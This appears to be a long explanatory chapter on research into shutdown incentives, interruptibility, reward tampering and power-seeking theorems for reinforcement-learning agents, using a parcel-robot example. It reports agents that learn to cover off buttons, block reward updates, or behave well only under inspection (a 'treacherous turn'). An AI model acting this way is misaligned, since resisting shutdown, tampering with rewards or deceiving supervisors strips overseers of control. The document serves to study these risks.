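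A *modified-action MDP* adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a occurs in state s when the agent's policy is π. If this always equals the policy's probability π(a | s), the model is an ordinary MDP. Otherwise, the model can describe a supervisor's override, a ban on certain actions or a damaged motor.

In a version of the parcel robot with γ = 0.9, the supervisor replaces the robot's chosen action half of the time while its button is exposed. The replacement action is standing still, which earns nothing and changes nothing. Once the cover is on, nobody can override the robot. Its expected discounted total reward is 5 if it carries parcels and never tries to fit the cover, and about 8.2 if it keeps trying to fit the cover until it succeeds, so the policy that earns the most reward fits the cover.

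A robot trained with Q-learning does not fit the cover over the button. Q-learning assigns carrying a parcel a value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and fitting the cover a value of 9. The value for carrying is calculated as if the robot will be free to carry a parcel in every later minute, but the robot actually earns 5. Sarsa learns from the actions that actually occur. Its values end up at about 8.4 for carrying and 9 for fitting the cover, so a robot trained with Sarsa fits the cover.

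The result is different if a press moves the robot into an "off" state, as in the original example. That state is part of the MDP, so Q-learning takes it into account and, at γ = 0.9, would learn to fit the cover. Q-learning ignores an interruption only if it replaces the agent's action and the training data records the replacement. If the log records that the robot carried a parcel when it stood still, Q-learning will lower its value estimate for carrying because of the lost minute. Leike and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that the result for Q-learning applies to overriding the agent's action, not to forcing it to stay in the same state.

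### What each algorithm learns

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives for an agent to avoid overrides. An adversarial state incentive leads it to steer towards states where overrides are rarer, for instance by hiding or by disabling an off switch. An adversarial policy incentive leads it to change the behaviour that triggers overrides, for instance by adopting a policy that looks harmless to an inspector. They studied four algorithms whose objectives have the same solutions in an ordinary MDP but not in a modified-action MDP.

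Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward. Because the objective is the reward received, its solution is the best policy given the overrides, and both incentives are present. This proof covers only the objective. The version Langlois and Everitt ran searches locally, so it can get stuck before finding the best policy.

Q-learning converges to the policy that would be optimal if nobody modified the agent's actions, so it has neither incentive. The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, and Langlois and Everitt note that no general exploration rule can guarantee this when someone may replace its actions.

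Sarsa comes in two versions. *Virtual Sarsa* updates with a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, like Orseau and Armstrong's repaired version, and converges to the same policy as Q-learning. *Empirical Sarsa* updates with the action that actually occurs. This accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one, so the algorithm has the state incentive without the policy incentive. Its equations don't always have a solution, but when they do, the algorithm converges to it under similar conditions on exploration.

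On-policy algorithms evaluate the policy they are following, while off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can evaluate a different one. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ignores overrides, so this difference can't be the whole explanation, although Leike and colleagues had thought it separated the algorithms that ignore overrides from those that don't.

To see the differences in practice, Langlois and Everitt built a task with a flawed reward function and a supervisor. The agent first chooses between a simulated job and a real one. In the simulation, the reward is 0 for doing the job properly and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In the real job, the rewards are 2 and 3 respectively. If the agent chooses the real job, the supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent loses 3.

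In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real job and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical Sarsa learned that this would happen and chose to exploit the simulation instead. Evolution strategies found the policy that behaves properly in the simulation and exploits the flaw in the real job. Langlois and Everitt compare this policy to a "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for an agent that behaves well until it can safely stop. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the lowest reward, but Langlois and Everitt say they are arguably the best algorithms to have, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. The deceptive policy was hard to find, and evolution strategies needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other algorithms.

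The experiments also included slightly altered versions of two of the 2017 gridworlds. One was the off-switch environment. In the other, the agent passes a flask of whisky that gives a small reward but makes most of its later moves random.

| Algorithm | Policy it aims for | Supervised task | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best if there were no overrides | Exploits openly | No | Yes |
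| Virtual Sarsa | Best if there were no overrides | Exploits openly | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Allows for later overrides only | Exploits the simulation | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Best given all overrides | Exploits when unobserved | Yes | No |

The last two columns show opposite results because both environments change the agent's actions. An algorithm that ignores its supervisor's overrides will also ignore the effects of whisky. Designers can get the right behaviour in both cases, but only by deciding which disturbances count as overrides. If the log records the move the drunken agent intended rather than the random one it made, the whisky's effect becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky.

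### From small grids to large systems

Leike and colleagues describe their environments as "minimal safety checks". An algorithm that fails on such a simple problem is unlikely to be safe on a harder one, but passing is much weaker evidence of safety. The off-switch results for Q-learning come from conditions close to those of the theorem, with a separate table entry for every state and millions of training steps. Even so, Langlois and Everitt had to replace the learning rate from their proofs with a fixed one, because with the original rate it took extremely long to learn how much a permanent interruption lowers total reward. With the fixed rate, individual runs of Virtual Sarsa switched back and forth between strategies.

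A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so what it learns from one situation changes its estimates for others, and the convergence theorems don't cover this case. Seemingly minor settings can also matter. Rainbow normally updates its estimates from several consecutive steps of experience. Leike and colleagues cut this to one, because with three steps the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Over the extra steps, the algorithm learns from the actions that were actually taken, which makes it partly on-policy. By the same reasoning, a setting that an engineer chooses to speed up training could also change what an agent learns about its off switch. Knowing that a deep agent is based on Q-learning is therefore not enough to predict how it will treat interruptions.

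Less is known about policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and are the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether these methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues say that they are not safely interruptible without modification, but that a simple change sometimes makes them so. Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, REINFORCE, on a small task that favours whichever actions the policy makes least likely. REINFORCE learned a different policy from the other four algorithms and earned less reward than any of them. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to later work.

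Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models a text version of the off-switch environment without training them in it or telling them the goal. GPT-4.1-mini averaged about −46 on both the visible reward and the hidden score. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, so an agent that never reached the goal would score close to this, and the result is little evidence of how the model responds to the switch.

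Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best result, but its score was just as uninformative. On that score alone, it would have passed as safely interruptible, because it got about 41 on the hidden score and −2 on the visible reward, roughly what an agent would get if it always took the direct route and accepted the interruptions. When Çağatan and Zhao inspected its reasoning, they found that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an object to collect. It entered the cell to pick the object up, and when the cell froze it, it concluded that it had succeeded.

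Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller language models by reinforcement learning, but in four of the other environments, so their study doesn't show whether training would teach a language model to press the button. Testing this would require giving an agent that understands the switch some practice with interruptions, and comparing training algorithms. Realistic tasks would also help show whether a result depends on the grid. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, for example, rewrites its gridworlds as office jobs such as migrating a database.

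### Which reward function judges the future

People may also want to change what an agent is working towards. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues studied this case with causal influence diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They distinguish the *implemented* reward function, usually a computer program, from the *intended* one, which would reward the task the designers have in mind. In the diagram, the implemented function has a node at every time step. An arrow runs into each node from the agent's previous action, because the agent might edit the program or influence the people who update it.

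Suppose the parcel robot works a ten-hour shift and can carry 10 parcels an hour, for one point each. The supervisor plans to replace its reward function after five hours with one that gives a point for each shelf tidied, and the robot can tidy 12 shelves an hour. Before then, the robot can spend half an hour either blocking this update or writing its own, which would give it 1,000 points an hour whatever it did. We assume that it would do nothing after making its own update.

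| How the robot evaluates its plans | Accept the update | Block it | Write its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | 110 | 95 | **5,045** |
| By today's reward function, expecting its goal to change | 50 | **95** | 45 |
| By today's reward function, as if its goal will never change | **100** | 95 | 95 |

The first row shows the standard reinforcement learning agent. In the diagram, a path runs from its action through the next reward function to the reward it receives, so it may have an incentive to tamper with the function. Everitt and colleagues note an exception for an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state. The standard agent has no particular incentive to keep its present goal. If it couldn't write its own reward function, it would prefer the supervisor's update, because shelves give more reward than parcels.

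The other two rows use *current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. The agent judges every imagined future by the reward function it has now. A later function can't raise the score directly, so the agent has no reason to write a generous one. But the later function can still affect the score indirectly if the agent expects its later self to follow it. The morning's action affects the afternoon's reward function, which affects the afternoon's actions, which affect how many parcels arrive. The robot in the second row blocks the update to protect those deliveries.

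The robot in the third row plans as though it will keep carrying parcels all afternoon whatever happens to its reward function. This assumption also removes the indirect path. Blocking the update would mean carrying five fewer parcels for no apparent benefit, so the robot lets the supervisor go ahead, and in the afternoon it tidies shelves.

Omohundro's argument that agents will protect their goals therefore applies to the second kind of agent, which judges the future by its present goal and foresees that the goal may change. Intelligence alone doesn't determine which kind an agent will be. Everitt and colleagues suggest, by analogy with the results on interruption, that some versions of Sarsa may naturally plan for changes to their reward function, while Q-learning may naturally ignore them.

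A gridworld example illustrates the three designs. The agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function rewards rocks. The user corrects this mistake if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change its rewards directly by stepping on certain tiles. An optimal standard agent changes its reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that plans for changes to its reward function avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that ignores such changes does not try to avoid the user, so the user corrects its reward function and it then collects diamonds.

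Ignoring changes to its reward function has drawbacks for the agent in the last case. It may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and later have to push them out again. It also does nothing to protect its reward function against accidents. According to Everitt and colleagues, designers have to decide whether this protection matters more than the freedom to make corrections.

An agent that plans for changes to its reward function would want only to preserve it, provided three assumptions hold. The function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, carry no information about how the world works, and score states of the world rather than the reward function itself. The first assumption fails if other people can read the agent's code, and the agent might then change its goal to convince them that it will cooperate. The second fails if the user's corrections reveal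 something useful, and the agent might then provoke corrections. For an agent that ignores future changes, the first and third assumptions are enough to remove any incentive to influence its reward function.

### Agents that learn what the user wants

An agent that ignores future corrections also won't prepare for them. Everitt and colleagues discuss two designs for agents that do. In the first, the agent treats the user's words and actions as evidence about a fixed intended reward function that it cannot influence. Under assumptions like the three above, its only reason to interfere with this evidence is to make it more informative. That is mostly desirable, but it could include interrogating the user by force. The designers also have to tell the agent how the evidence relates to what the user wants. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

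In the second design, the agent pursues the reward function that the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy all along. Manipulating the user then doesn't help the agent, because the manipulation didn't happen in the hypothetical case. But the agent may also disregard a real correction that the user would not have made in that case. Everitt and colleagues suggest having the agent in either design ignore future changes to the learning process when it plans, so that the user can replace the process if it goes wrong.

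A reward function can receive false information even if nobody has tampered with it. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its sensor readings. The car believes that it hasn't moved, so exploiting the bug would earn it no reward. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent has no incentive to alter the model that produces them.

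Everitt and colleagues worked out these designs in theory and left practical algorithms and testing to later work. They preferred redesigning the objective to isolating or encrypting the reward process, because they thought a sufficiently capable agent might get around most defences. Recent guidance for developers relies more on isolation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown mechanisms that operate outside an agent's reasoning loop and that the agent cannot tamper with. Such a mechanism would stop the parcel robot from covering its button, but it would not have helped with Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot, which learned to stay indoors without ever touching its off switch.

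## Theorems that count how many reward functions favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) ask how often the optimal policy in a Markov decision process keeps the agent running when the environment is fixed and the reward function varies. The agent sees the full state of its environment, and its rewards depend only on which state it is in.

### Three places to work

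Suppose the parcel robot starts its shift at a dock. It can let the supervisor switch it off, or it can drive into a corridor that leads to a packing bench, some shelves and a loading bay. Once it reaches one of these three stations or is switched off, it stays in that state for good. Each move takes a minute.

Turner and colleagues describe a possible future by how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. If a policy takes the agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its future is

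f(γ) = e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …

where e(s) is a list with a 1 for state s and a 0 for every other state. Multiplying each entry of f by that state's reward and adding up the results gives the policy's total discounted reward. F(s) is the set of all futures that the agent can bring about from state s. In the warehouse, F(Off) contains one future and F(Corridor) contains three.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by taking the best total reward the agent could get from a state and averaging this over many reward functions:

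POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward of an optimal policy for R, and E is the average over draws of R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front converts the discounted total into a reward per step, because the total would tend to grow without limit as γ approached 1.

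Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. A robot that is off receives R(Off) every minute, so the POWER of Off is the average of one draw, 1/2. A robot in the corridor can go to whichever of the three stations has the highest reward. The largest of k draws averages k/(k + 1), so the corridor's POWER is 3/4. Staying on raises the robot's POWER only because the robot can then choose between stations. If the corridor led to only one station, its POWER would be 1/2, the same as for Off.

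These figures depend on the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function we drew rewarded only being off, Off would have the highest POWER of any state. The definition also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every reward function. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a person therefore has the power to win. They define a variant for agents that know of only some policies. Under this variant, a state with two easy exits can have more POWER than one with three exits if the agent would almost certainly never discover two of the three.

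An action *seeks* more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to a state with at least as much POWER, but it may not be optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent chooses between a state with POWER 3/4 and one with POWER 2/3. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, going to the state with more POWER is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

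### How often shutdown is optimal

To see how often the warehouse robot should accept shutdown, we can compare its two choices at the dock directly. Shutdown gives R(Off) in every later minute. Driving on gives one minute of R(Corridor) and then the best station's reward for good. After rescaling, shutdown is better when

R(Off) > (1 − γ) × R(Corridor) + γ × (the highest station reward)

Since R(Off) is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that it falls below any number in that range is the number itself. The right-hand side has mean (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, so staying on is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/4. This probability is close to a half when γ is near 0, where only the next minute's reward matters, and 72.5 per cent at γ = 0.9. As γ approaches 1, it approaches three quarters, so shutdown is optimal for about one reward function in four. With k stations instead of three, shutdown would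 be optimal for about one in k + 1 in the same limit.

### What "most" means

A uniform distribution is only one way of weighing reward functions. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by shuffling rewards. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, a collection called its *orbit*. Staying on is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour staying on as strictly favour shutdown. In symbols, a ≥most a′ means that for every reward function R,

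|{R′ in the orbit of R : a is better}| ≥ |{R′ in the orbit of R : a′ is better}|

Reward functions for which the two options are equally good don't count on either side. The full definition applies the same shuffling to whole distributions over reward functions. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, shuffling leaves the distribution unchanged, and the statement becomes an ordinary comparison of two probabilities.

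The proof pairs each reward function that favours shutdown in the long run with one that favours staying on, by swapping the reward for Off with the reward for the packing bench. Different starting functions give different results, so the reward functions that favour shutdown can never outnumber those that favour staying on. In the warehouse, swapping with the shelves or the loading bay works equally well, so every reward function that favours shutdown has three partners that favour staying on. The definition of "most" guarantees much less than this, since an even split would satisfy it. Turner and colleagues leave open whether more possible swaps always mean a stronger tendency.

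A set of futures F *contains a copy* of another set F′ if swapping some pairs of states turns every future in F′ into a future in F. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with two rooms. In the left room, the agent can stay in the lower state or alternate between the lower and upper states. In the right room, it can also stay in the upper state. Swapping each state on the left with its counterpart on the right turns both of the left room's futures into futures of the right room, so the right room's set of futures contains a copy of the left's, plus one more future. With independent uniform rewards and γ near 1, the lower state has a POWER of about 7/12 on the left and 2/3 on the right.

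### The two main results

One theorem concerns keeping options open, and it holds for every discount factor from 0 to 1. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ)

The same reasoning applies to actions. Write F(s, a) for the futures that begin with action a in state s. If F(s, a) contains a copy of F(s, a′), then a is optimal for most reward functions compared with a′. This requires that the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of these actions, or an equivalent one, in s. Action a also seeks more POWER than a′ for most reward functions if the agent cannot return to s after taking a′. For example, Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options.

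Exact copies are rare, however, and shutdown usually doesn't satisfy the condition when γ is below 1, because the robot can enter Off at once but has to pass through the corridor before it can settle anywhere else. Suppose there are two corridors in a row, and the reward is 0 in one state and 1 in all the others. If the 0 is in either corridor, the robot does better to shut down immediately. If it is in Off, the robot does better to stay on, and if it is anywhere else, the choice makes no difference. Two members of this orbit therefore favour shutdown and only one favours staying on, for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Thorstad summarises the theorem as ranking shutdown below both rooms at every discount factor, but the theorem's condition fails in that example too, because the agent has to pass through a room's entrance.

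Turner and colleagues' theorem about shutdown therefore concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, the case they label γ = 1. Such an agent ignores everything temporary, including time spent in corridors. All that matters is the long-run pattern it ends up in, meaning the share of time it spends in each state. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run patterns that the agent can reach. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that the states in these patterns appear in no other pattern that could be uniquely best for some reward function. Then

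P(some pattern in D is optimal) ≥most P(some pattern in D′ is optimal)

Agents of this kind therefore tend not to end up in any one state for good if they could settle elsewhere. They can still pass through ordinary states, as a robot may cross the centre of a room many times without staying there for ever. But an agent can't leave a shutdown state, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game *Pac-Man*, where the player can run into a ghost or head towards one of thousands of other long-run patterns. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

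Whether the result carries over to a high discount factor γ depends on the reward function. If staying on gives a strictly higher long-run average reward than shutting down, it is also optimal once γ is close enough to 1, but no single value of γ is close enough for every reward function. Turner and colleagues left a general result about optimal actions near γ = 1 to future work.

### What the count adds to a causal diagram

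A causal diagram of the warehouse shows that the robot can have an instrumental control incentive on shutdown, but it doesn't show whether the robot gains by staying on or by being off. Counting the reward functions under which the robot gains by staying on gives an estimate of how often it does so, which depends on how the reward functions are weighted.

Counting reward functions also helps determine whether the reward for running, r, is usually larger than the reward for being off, s. If the robot could do only one thing while it was on, and r and s were drawn independently from the same distribution, r would be larger half of the time. With three stations to choose from, r is the highest of three such draws and exceeds s three times in four.

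That figure leaves out the reward the robot loses by resisting. An agent that maximises average reward over an unlimited future will accept any one-off loss to stay on, because a single loss doesn't change the average, but a lasting loss does. If guarding its button reduces the robot's reward by 0.2 every minute, the share of reward functions that favour staying on falls from 75 per cent to about 55. With a loss of 0.5 a minute, it is about 27 per cent. The tendency to resist can therefore disappear in an environment where resisting greatly reduces reward, even though staying on still leaves more options.

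### Dreamland

Thorstad objects that the count depends on details of the environment that shouldn't matter much. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a closed network in which the agent can move between any two states but can never leave. Nothing happens there except harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain copies of the futures available elsewhere, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in.

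In the warehouse, five dream states would be enough to reverse the result. With γ near 1, the optimal policy is to go to the best of eight states, five of which are in Dreamland, so entering is optimal with probability 5/8. Entering also gives the robot a POWER of 5/6, compared with 3/4 in the corridor, even though a dreaming robot is about as useful to its supervisor as one that is off.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unappealing answers. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then teaching agents about Dreamland would be a simple remedy for the threat. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer, but he argues that it gives up the state-counting style of argument that made shutdown look unattractive.

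Dreamland does not contradict the theorem, because Turner and colleagues claim a tendency only in environments with a particular structure, which Dreamland lacks. But accepting the remedy would be a mistake, because a robot rewarded only for delivering parcels would get no reward in any dream state and would stay out of them however many there were. The figure of 5/8 includes reward functions that give one way of counting sheep as much reward as an engineer would give for delivering parcels.

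A better answer is to count only the reward functions that give every dream state the same reward. Dreamland then counts as a single outcome, and entering it is optimal for only a quarter of these functions.

| Environment, with γ near 1 | States that share a reward | Share of reward functions favouring inactivity |
|---|---|---|
| Off against three stations | None | 1/4 |
| Five dream states against three stations | None | 5/8 |
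| Five dream states against three stations | The dream states | 1/4 |
| Five dream states against three stations | The dream states; also the stations | 1/2 |

So Thorstad goes too far if he means that this answer rules out counting. But it does mean that counting needs a reason to treat the stations as three outcomes and the dream states as one. That reason has to come from what designers reward or what agents learn to care about, not from symmetries in the environment. For a warehouse robot, such a reason seems easy to find, since its owners care whether it packs or shelves but not which dream state it is in.

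The same difficulty can arise without Dreamland, because the modeller decides what counts as a separate state. Suppose the off button cuts power to the robot's motors but not to its computer, and the state includes a log of every command the computer issues. If the warehouse is deterministic, the robot has as many possible futures after someone presses the button as before, each with its own log. A count over all reward functions on logs would then show no tendency to avoid the button.

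Another argument for staying on does not use relabelling. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) compares what an agent could bring about if it survived with what would happen if it didn't. If a surviving agent could do nothing and so produce the same outcome as if it had died, then surviving is at least as good under every utility function and strictly better under some. Dreamland is not a counterexample, because the outcomes inside it are not available outside. If the agent could enter later, staying out for now would keep those outcomes available too.

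Tarsney says this takes some idealisation, because an idle robot isn't quite the same as one that is off. It uses electricity, and its supervisor may keep trying to stop it. He also expects real choices to satisfy the condition rarely if ever, because nearly every action rules something out.

Tarsney's result is weaker when he allows relabelling. An agent with random goals is then at least as likely to choose the option that contains a copy of the other, but not always more likely. In his example, the first option gives three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the first two outcomes shows that the second option contains a copy of the first, plus another lottery. But an agent prefers the second option exactly when it prefers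 the second outcome to the first, which happens half of the time with random goals.

### Permuted rewards and actual agents

Thorstad's other objection is that we can't predict how a particular agent will behave from facts about shuffled rewards. He imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it shuts itself down. If we moved the 3 to a state in the right-hand room, the resulting agent would go there instead. But the original agent acts on its own values and has no reason to care what it would do with different ones.

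Thorstad (2024) adds in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that this remains true if the agent is unsure of its reward function. The agent already accounts for that uncertainty when it maximises expected reward, so the shuffled versions don't affect its choice. They matter only if a slightly different design or training process could easily have produced one of them.

Thorstad doubts that it could. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think he could easily have had these values the other way round. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, three quarters of the permutations give a crime the highest value, but that does little to raise the chance that he will commit one.

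Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this, noting that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't reward bad forms of power-seeking. Thorstad answers that this claim needs an argument, and he is right that the theorems don't contain one.

Tarsney gives the count a more limited purpose. He uses random goals to represent an observer's ignorance. The observer rules out no utility function in advance and treats every permutation of the utilities as equally likely, but assumes that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. On this reading, the theorems support a prediction by someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals. That is a reasonable starting point, but people who train a system for a particular job know more than that.

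We can work out how much their knowledge would have to matter. Each reward function that favours shutdown in the warehouse has three partners that favour staying on. If training makes it w times as likely as each partner, shutdown is optimal with probability w/(w + 3), so the tendency to stay on disappears at w = 3. With a thousand stations, w would have to be a thousand. Training can select very strongly, though. For example, we don't expect a program trained to win at chess to be as likely to aim for losing as for winning.

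Thorstad's analogy with the old lady is also less reassuring for shutdown than for crime. Moral education pushes people away from robbery, whereas ordinary task rewards push a robot towards staying on, because a robot that is off delivers no parcels. Designers who reward only the task will probably strengthen the tendency for reward functions to favour staying on, and those who want to reverse it have to reward something else as well. However, this argument is close to Omohundro's about the chess robot, and it depends on which goals people give to machines, not on how many possible goals there are.

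The theorems still explain why an observer who knows nothing about an optimal agent's goals can sensibly guess that it will make the choice that preserves more distinct outcomes. They don't show that the agent would gather resources at other people's expense. Turner and colleagues offer that only as a conjecture for γ close to 1, and say their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Thorstad points out that an agent could also want a better position from which to save whales, so a preference for POWER is far weaker than a drive to disempower humanity.

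Real agents also see only part of their environment, and training rarely makes them optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli therefore extend the approach to other kinds of decision-makers, including some that learn by interacting with their environment.

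## Theorems about trained and imperfect agents

Turner and Tadepalli's extension covers agents that make mistakes. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training.

### Retargetable decisions

Suppose the parcel robot is again choosing between Off and the three stations, but unreliably. It picks the place with the highest reward 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. If Off has the highest reward, the robot shuts down with probability 0.7. Swapping Off's reward with that of the bench, the shelves or the loading bay lowers this probability to 0.1. These swaps therefore turn every reward function that makes the robot favour shutdown into three that make it favour staying on, just as they do for an optimal robot.

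The count is the same for a robot that always picks the place with the *lowest* reward. It shuts down only if Off has the lowest reward, and any of the three swaps sends it to a station instead. The result holds even for a robot that chooses badly, as long as changing its rewards changes where it goes.

Turner and Tadepalli call this property *retargetability*. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that a decision procedure picks an outcome from the set A when its settings are θ. The settings may be a reward function or any other parameters that we can shuffle. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some permutation φ satisfies the following for every θ:

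if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ)

Here φ·θ is the shuffled version of θ. Suppose that m permutations do this, that no two of them ever lead to the same settings, and that the shuffled settings always stay within the collection we are counting. Then in every orbit, at least m times as many settings favour B as favour A. More swaps therefore guarantee a stronger tendency, which answers the question Turner and colleagues had left open.

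A robot that always shuts down, regardless of its reward function, is not retargetable. A robot that picks one of the four places at random is trivially retargetable, since it stays on three times in four under every reward function. But it has to choose a destination at random and then get there, which Turner and Tadepalli compare with driving to a random destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. A robot that moved its wheels at random might never leave the dock.

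### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player starts on a platform and can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose the player will die unless it goes down immediately. An agent that compares only the immediate rewards for these five actions will choose one of the other four under about four fifths of reward functions, so it usually dies. An agent that chooses by final outcome usually goes down, because it can reach many more outcomes by staying alive. Both agents are retargetable, but the theorem gives opposite predictions about their survival. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than over outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

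In one example, a trained agent's reward depends on the keys, swords, torches and amulets it holds at the end. DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever values the items are given. DQN is therefore not retargetable away from the first room.

Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, which contain a sword, and each kind of item has a different positive value. If the trained agent stays in the first room with its key, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values would then make the agent leave to get the sword, so this algorithm is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, which is much better at exploring the game, to be retargetable too.

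In this part of the paper, Turner and Tadepalli reason about what each algorithm can find and don't report new training runs. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because engineers want methods that work for many tasks, and that such methods will eventually produce agents that seek power under most reward functions. In 2022 they thought that reinforcement learning agents were not yet dangerous in this way only because they couldn't learn the complex sequences of actions needed to seek power.

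Even if an agent can be trained for many tasks, some outcomes may be harder to train than others. Designers could deliberately make a training method hard to retarget toward avoiding shutdown, for example by having the agent imitate people who always comply with requests to stop.

### What reward does in training

In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) wrote that his theorems suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", since most goals conflict with ours. He was much more sceptical about the results for optimal policies by May 2023, when he added a note to his first post about them, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives a very unrealistic picture of the role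 of reward functions in reinforcement learning. He added that the work on retargetability treats reward functions more realistically.

The theorems about optimal policies treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In training, however, engineers use rewards to adjust a neural network. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that these adjustments affect how the network generalises, but don't ensure that it will try to maximise reward in situations unlike its training. A robot rewarded for carrying parcels might learn a goal that involves parcels, a goal of reaching the packing bench, or nothing we would call a goal. The share of reward functions that favour staying on therefore doesn't measure the share of trained agents that will try to stay on.

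Turner's note gives his judgement about how much we can learn from the theorems about trained agents. He doesn't retract any theorem, and he leaves open what goals training produces.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent learns a goal in training. They represent the goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one the engineers used. A goal is *training-compatible* if the agent's behaviour in every state it visited during training is optimal for that goal.

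In the video game *CoinRun*, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fits both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the trained agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. Competently pursuing an unintended goal in a new situation is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

To apply this to shutdown, suppose the parcel robot's owners move it to a new warehouse after training. It can accept shutdown, or it can go to a new bench, new shelves or a new loading bay and stay there. It can't return to the old warehouse, and nobody shut it down during training. Its past behaviour therefore doesn't constrain how much reward its learned goal gives to any of these four outcomes.

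The proof also requires that the robot couldn't have reached the new warehouse during training. If a door had led there, a robot whose goal gave the new bench an enormous reward would have gone through it. Since the trained robot stayed in the old building, that goal would not be training-compatible.

### The reward swap

In Krakovna and Kramar's model, rewards are never negative, and the agent gets the reward for shutdown only once. A *recurrent state* is one that the agent can keep returning to with certainty. The bench is recurrent because the robot can stay there. Let V be the expected discounted number of times the robot is at the bench, where being there after one step counts as 1, after two steps as γ, after three as γ², and so on. Shutdown can be optimal only if

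r(Off) ≥ V × r(bench)

If V is greater than 1, Off must have a higher reward than the bench, unless both rewards are zero. Swapping the two rewards lets the robot collect the higher one repeatedly at the bench, whereas shutting down gives it the lower one once, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

For example, if the bench is one step away and γ = 0.9, then V = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose the reward is 12 for Off, 1 for the bench and 0 for the other two stations. Shutting down is then worth 12 and staying at the bench is worth 10, so the robot accepts shutdown. After the swap, shutting down is worth 1 and staying at the bench is worth 120.

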